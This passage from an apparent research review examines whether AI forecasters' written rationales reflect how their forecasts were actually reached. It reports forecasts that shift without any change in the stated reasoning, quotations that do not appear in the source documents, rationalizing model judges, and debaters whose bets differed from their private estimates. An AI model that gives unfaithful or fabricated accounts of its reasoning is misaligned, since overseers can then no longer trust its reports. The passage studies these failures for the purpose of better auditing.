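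The 23% is a rough figure. Each forecast was an average of three runs, so chance probably caused some of the shifts. The researchers also measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and characters, so the reasoning could score as very different without mentioning the article that moved the forecast.

The same model disclosed its use of planted evidence much more often. When the researchers added a made-up article to the prompt, the model followed and cited it on 81% of 489 questions, and followed it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. A critic who checks sources could therefore have caught most of these errors, though a better forecaster would have followed the articles less often.

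A larger model from the same family produced forecasts that were mostly fixed before it wrote any reasons. The researchers gave it the same articles but made it answer immediately, without reasoning. On 67% of questions, the immediate answer matched the one it usually gave after reasoning, and its average confidence on each question was strongly correlated between the two conditions (0.90). Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. The written reasons could still be partly faithful, because the articles they cite may have produced the immediate answer. But when a critic challenges a step in the written argument, the answer often did not depend on that step.

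The researchers also trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the smaller model's internal activity whether its answer would be right. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. It was no better than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the improvement is much like that from ordinary recalibration. But in the 107 cases where the forecast changed without a change in the reasoning, the probe's estimate shifted in the same direction as the forecast 79% of the time. Someone with access to the model's internals can therefore detect influences that a reader of the rationale would miss.

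*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) tested newer models on whether clinical trials would finish or stop early. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6-terra read 250 trial protocols, gave a forecast for each and quoted up to five passages as evidence. Deleting the quoted passages changed DeepSeek's forecasts 1.4 times as much as deleting random passages of similar length, and GPT's 1.2 times as much. For 37% of the protocols, DeepSeek gave exactly the same probability when all its quoted passages were deleted. Across this task and a second one, estimating how many participants a trial would enrol, 16% to 19% of the models' quotations did not appear in the protocol.

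Deletion is an imperfect test, because a protocol may repeat the same information elsewhere. Shen also ran the test on a simple statistical model whose explanation lists the largest terms in its own calculation, so the explanation is faithful by construction. The statistical model's ratio was 2.6 on the first task, well above the language models'. On the second task, all three models had ratios between 1.8 and 1.9. The evidence the language models stated therefore affected their forecasts, but how much depended on the task.

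#### Asking for more justification

A rationale can contain everything needed to derive the answer without having helped produce it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) therefore adds a test of necessity, which a rationale passes if altering it changes the answer. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), requiring DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was needed raised the average number of steps from 12.3 to 17.6, but necessity only rose from 14.1% to 15.4%, a negligible change on 100 examples. The task was to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, which a strong model can do without written steps. Forecasts that need a calculation may depend more on the written steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

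Larger models may also explain themselves better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models succeeded more often, which suggests that they could better identify what they had relied on. Prompting the models with a rationale made their edits more like human edits, but those edits changed the decision less often. A developer who chose the prompt that produced the most convincing explanations would therefore have got less faithful ones.

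Critics can rationalize too. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes model judges that justify their rankings with features that did not determine those rankings. Rationalization matters less in a critic than in a forecaster, because an objection can be correct and useful even if it was not the critic's real reason for doubt. But a forecaster who answers the objection may not have addressed the real reason.

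*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) identifies misplaced trust in persuasive reasoning as the main danger for the forecaster. The debaters whose bets differed from the estimates in their private reasoning are a simple case, because a reader could compare the two numbers.

### Whether flawed reasoning means a wrong forecast

Even if a forecast rests on its stated reasons, a flaw in them might not matter much. Before training DeepForecaster, Chai and colleagues examined 150 forecasts by leading AI agents on 30 live Polymarket questions. They checked the errors by hand and found that some agents overstated their evidence, reasoned illogically or changed their probabilities without enough support. Forecasts with these errors picked the right outcome about as often as forecasts without them.

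Chai and colleagues conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. Their result could equally mean that these errors do no harm, but the sample is too small to show that. Suppose half of the 150 forecasts contained an error and about 75% of all forecasts were right. The difference in accuracy between the two halves would then have a standard error of 7 percentage points, and a 95% margin of about 14 points either way. Even if errors lowered accuracy by 10 points, the study could easily have missed the effect. The sample also contains less information than 150 separate questions would, because it has about five forecasts per question and many of those are right or wrong together.

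Counting right answers also misses the damage that overstated evidence is most likely to do. An agent that says 90% when the chance is 70% picks the right side as often as one that says 70%, but it scores no better than a constant forecast of 50%. A critic who stopped agents from overstating their evidence could therefore improve calibration a great deal without changing the share of right answers.

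A weak assumption clearly mattered in one of DeepForecaster's own forecasts, about whether anyone would say "leprechaun" in a certain episode of a television series. The version trained with GRPO began at 4% because the word is uncommon. It raised its forecast to 95% after finding that a central character is half leprechaun and that a market price strongly favoured yes, and the word was said. A critic could have seen from the first rationale that the forecast relied on how common the word is in general, but would have needed to know something about the series to correct it.

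#### Marking the evidence after the event

*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the evidence behind right and wrong forecasts on a larger scale. Six models answered up to 120 questions each, using only articles from before a set date. After each question resolved, another AI system collected the sources and events that seemed to explain the outcome. Chi and colleagues then checked how many of each forecast's sources were in that collection.

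When models could only search, 63.7% of the sources behind right forecasts were in the collection, compared with 61.5% for wrong ones. When they also had to draw a diagram of causes and effects, the gap was much wider, at 62.6% to 48.0%. That gap would have helped a critic who could recognise relevant sources tell right forecasts from wrong ones. But the diagrams did not improve accuracy, which was 64.4% with them and 68.8% with search alone.

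Hindsight may account for some of the gap. A system that knows the outcome tends to select sources that pointed towards it, and forecasters who relied on those sources will more often have been right. The collections also contained mistakes. Human reviewers accepted only 68% of the events they checked, and rejected 23% for factual errors such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the event.

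A critic who reviews a forecast before the event has to judge it by how good the reasoning looks. Yang and colleagues had a model mark forecasts on five qualities, including the choice of sources and whether the probability followed from the reasoning. On 170 forecasts, its marks differed from human raters' marks by an average of less than half a point out of 4. People and models can therefore agree on what good reasoning looks like, but this doesn't show that forecasts with high marks are more accurate.

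#### What text analysis finds in human rationales

Among people, the style of a rationale is related to the forecaster's accuracy. In 2021 Christopher Karvetski and colleagues, including Mellers and Tetlock, used automated text analysis on rationales from several forecasting tournaments. The best forecasters more often weighed conflicting considerations, compared the event with similar cases and wrote about the past. Training and teamwork, which make people more accurate, also made their rationales more like those of the best forecasters.

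These are differences between forecasters, and they can show up clearly over hundreds of rationales even if a single rationale reveals little about the forecast it accompanies, so they are compatible with the DeepForecaster audit. They may also be less useful for judging AI systems. A person who mentions a base rate without being asked has probably learned a good habit, but a bot may mention one only because it was prompted to. Once every rationale contains a base rate and a scenario for each outcome, a critic has to check whether the base rate is the right one.

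### Forecasts built from checkable parts

Instead of asking for better prose, a developer can make the model calculate its forecast from parts that a critic can check one by one. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, do this with a system called AuditForecast, which works as follows:

1. The model looks for a quantitative method that suits the question, such as a standard formula for how far a share price is likely to move in a week. It searches for the numbers the formula needs and calculates a base probability.
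2. It lists factors that the formula leaves out, with evidence for each. It checks that the base probability doesn't already include them (the scope check) and that no two of them reflect the same underlying cause (the independence check).
3. It gives each factor an odds multiplier, above 1 if the factor favours yes and below 1 if it favours no.
4. The system multiplies everything together and converts the result to a probability.

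If o₀ is the base odds and LR₁ to LRₙ are the multipliers, the final odds and probability are:

o = o₀ × LR₁ × … × LRₙ, and p = o / (1 + o)

Each multiplier should be a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event will happen divided by the probability of seeing it if the event won't. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the event happened.

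Suppose a model starts with a 30% probability that a company will file for a share listing by some deadline, which is odds of 0.43. The company has just hired banks to prepare the listing, so the model multiplies the odds by 1.5. Share prices have fallen, so it also multiplies them by 0.8. The odds become 0.43 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.51, or a probability of 34%. If the model then lists a news report that bankers are working on the filing, and multiplies by 1.5 again, the forecast rises to 44%. A critic can see from the list of multipliers that the hiring and the news report describe the same fact, and that counting it twice added 10 percentage points, whereas in a prose rationale they would look like two reasons to expect a filing.

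Cao and colleagues tested AuditForecast on 831 questions that resolved in April and May 2026. The table compares its Brier scores using GPT-5.4 with those of an ordinary agent that uses the same model to search and reason in prose.

| Questions | Ordinary agent | Market price | AuditForecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, all | 0.134 | 0.149 | 0.123 |
| Polymarket, shares | 0.106 | 0.127 | 0.095 |
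| Polymarket, cryptocurrency | 0.160 | 0.158 | 0.126 |
| Polymarket, sports | 0.254 | 0.254 | 0.252 |
| Kalshi, all | 0.103 | 0.106 | 0.087 |
| FutureX, all | 0.127 | | 0.092 |

More than half of AuditForecast's improvement on FutureX, a benchmark of questions from many websites, came from the easiest level. That level has about a tenth of the questions, and the ordinary agent did very badly on it (0.288, against 0.093 for AuditForecast). With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, AuditForecast improved the FutureX score only from 0.122 to 0.121, though it still clearly improved the scores on both markets. The published scores have no margins of error, and many of the questions are closely related.

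Most of the benefit seems to come from the formulas. On 369 Polymarket questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone had a Brier score of 0.098, and the factors improved that only to 0.094. Forecasts on Polymarket's sports questions, which have no such standard formula, hardly improved. The ordinary agent wasn't told to look for a formula, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from laying out the reasoning in separate parts. Brier scores alone also don't show whether calibration or resolution improved.

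To test the checks, Cao and colleagues removed them one at a time on 37 events. The complete system scored 0.076. It scored 0.082 without the scope check, the same without the independence check, and the same when the model combined the factors in prose instead of multiplying them. All three changes worsened the score, as expected, but each added only about 0.2 to the total squared error over the 37 events, as much as moving a single forecast from 40% to 60% on an event that didn't happen.

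#### Mistakes the parts reveal

The format allowed a detailed audit. After a set of share-price questions had resolved, a model judge reconstructed what had happened and compared it with the factors GPT-5.4 had listed. It found that 73% of the factors pointed in the right direction and 66% had multipliers of about the right size. The other multipliers were much more often too strong than too weak. These exaggerations compound quickly because each multiplier applies to the odds. From a base of 30%, three multipliers of 1.2 give 43%, while three of 1.5 give 59%.

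The judge also found that the agents had left out relevant factors they could have known about at the time. News of a ceasefire involving Iran drove much of a market rally in April, but only about half of the forecasts for April 22 listed it as a factor. The news often appeared in the agents' own search summaries, so a critic could have caught the omission by comparing the summary with the listed factors. But the judge knew the outcome, and a critic reading the same summary beforehand might not have recognized which news mattered.

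The final number follows from the parts in the list, so the arithmetic is faithful, but the parts themselves may not be. A model that was already going to output 44% could produce an equally orderly report by choosing multipliers that lead to that number.

In Shen's clinical-trial experiment, a critic whose objections came from measured facts improved forecast accuracy. Shen measured how often past trials with a certain feature, such as a requirement for laboratory confirmation of cancer, had stopped early. DeepSeek made a forecast, and a second copy of the model compared the draft with these figures. The second copy had to quote the protocol and could not make its own forecast. After revision, DeepSeek's accuracy, averaged over trials that finished and trials that stopped, rose from 61% to 71%. Telling DeepSeek to revise without the figures made almost no difference. Across five tasks, self-critique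 lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on average, and debate among copies raised it by 1.0.

When Shen reversed the figures, so that features of trials that had stopped early appeared to favour completion, DeepSeek's accuracy fell to 8 points below its starting level. GPT-5.6-terra was no less accurate with the reversed figures than with none, so it was apparently better at ignoring bad evidence. Shen scored only the predicted outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show whether a critic of this kind improves calibration.

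### What an outside reader can tell

A critic usually knows less about a question than the forecaster, who has read more and thought about it longer. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) measured how much that matters when AI research agents forecast their own experiments. Six models read recent papers on language processing, searched the literature and proposed 415 small experiments. For each, they wrote a short plan with a hypothesis and a numerical threshold, and gave the probability that the result would pass it. A fresh copy of the same model then made its own forecasts from the paper and the plans, without seeing the agent's reasoning or probabilities. Other models ran the experiments.

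The agents' Brier score was 0.192, which was 0.006 better than the outside readers' score. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse, so any advantage from the agents' extra work was small. Both did clearly better than the 0.240 scored by a forecast based only on how often such experiments had succeeded for the other papers. The average of all six models' outside forecasts scored 0.179, better than the agents.

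The readers did about as well as the agents without seeing the agents' reasons, which suggests that critics may not need to know everything the forecaster knows and that written rationales may add little. But Kanke warns that the design may partly explain the result, because each plan had to be complete enough for another model to carry out the experiment. Few forecasts about elections or share listings come with a description that complete. A reader with only a number and a paragraph of reasons may be missing facts that the forecaster used but did not write down.
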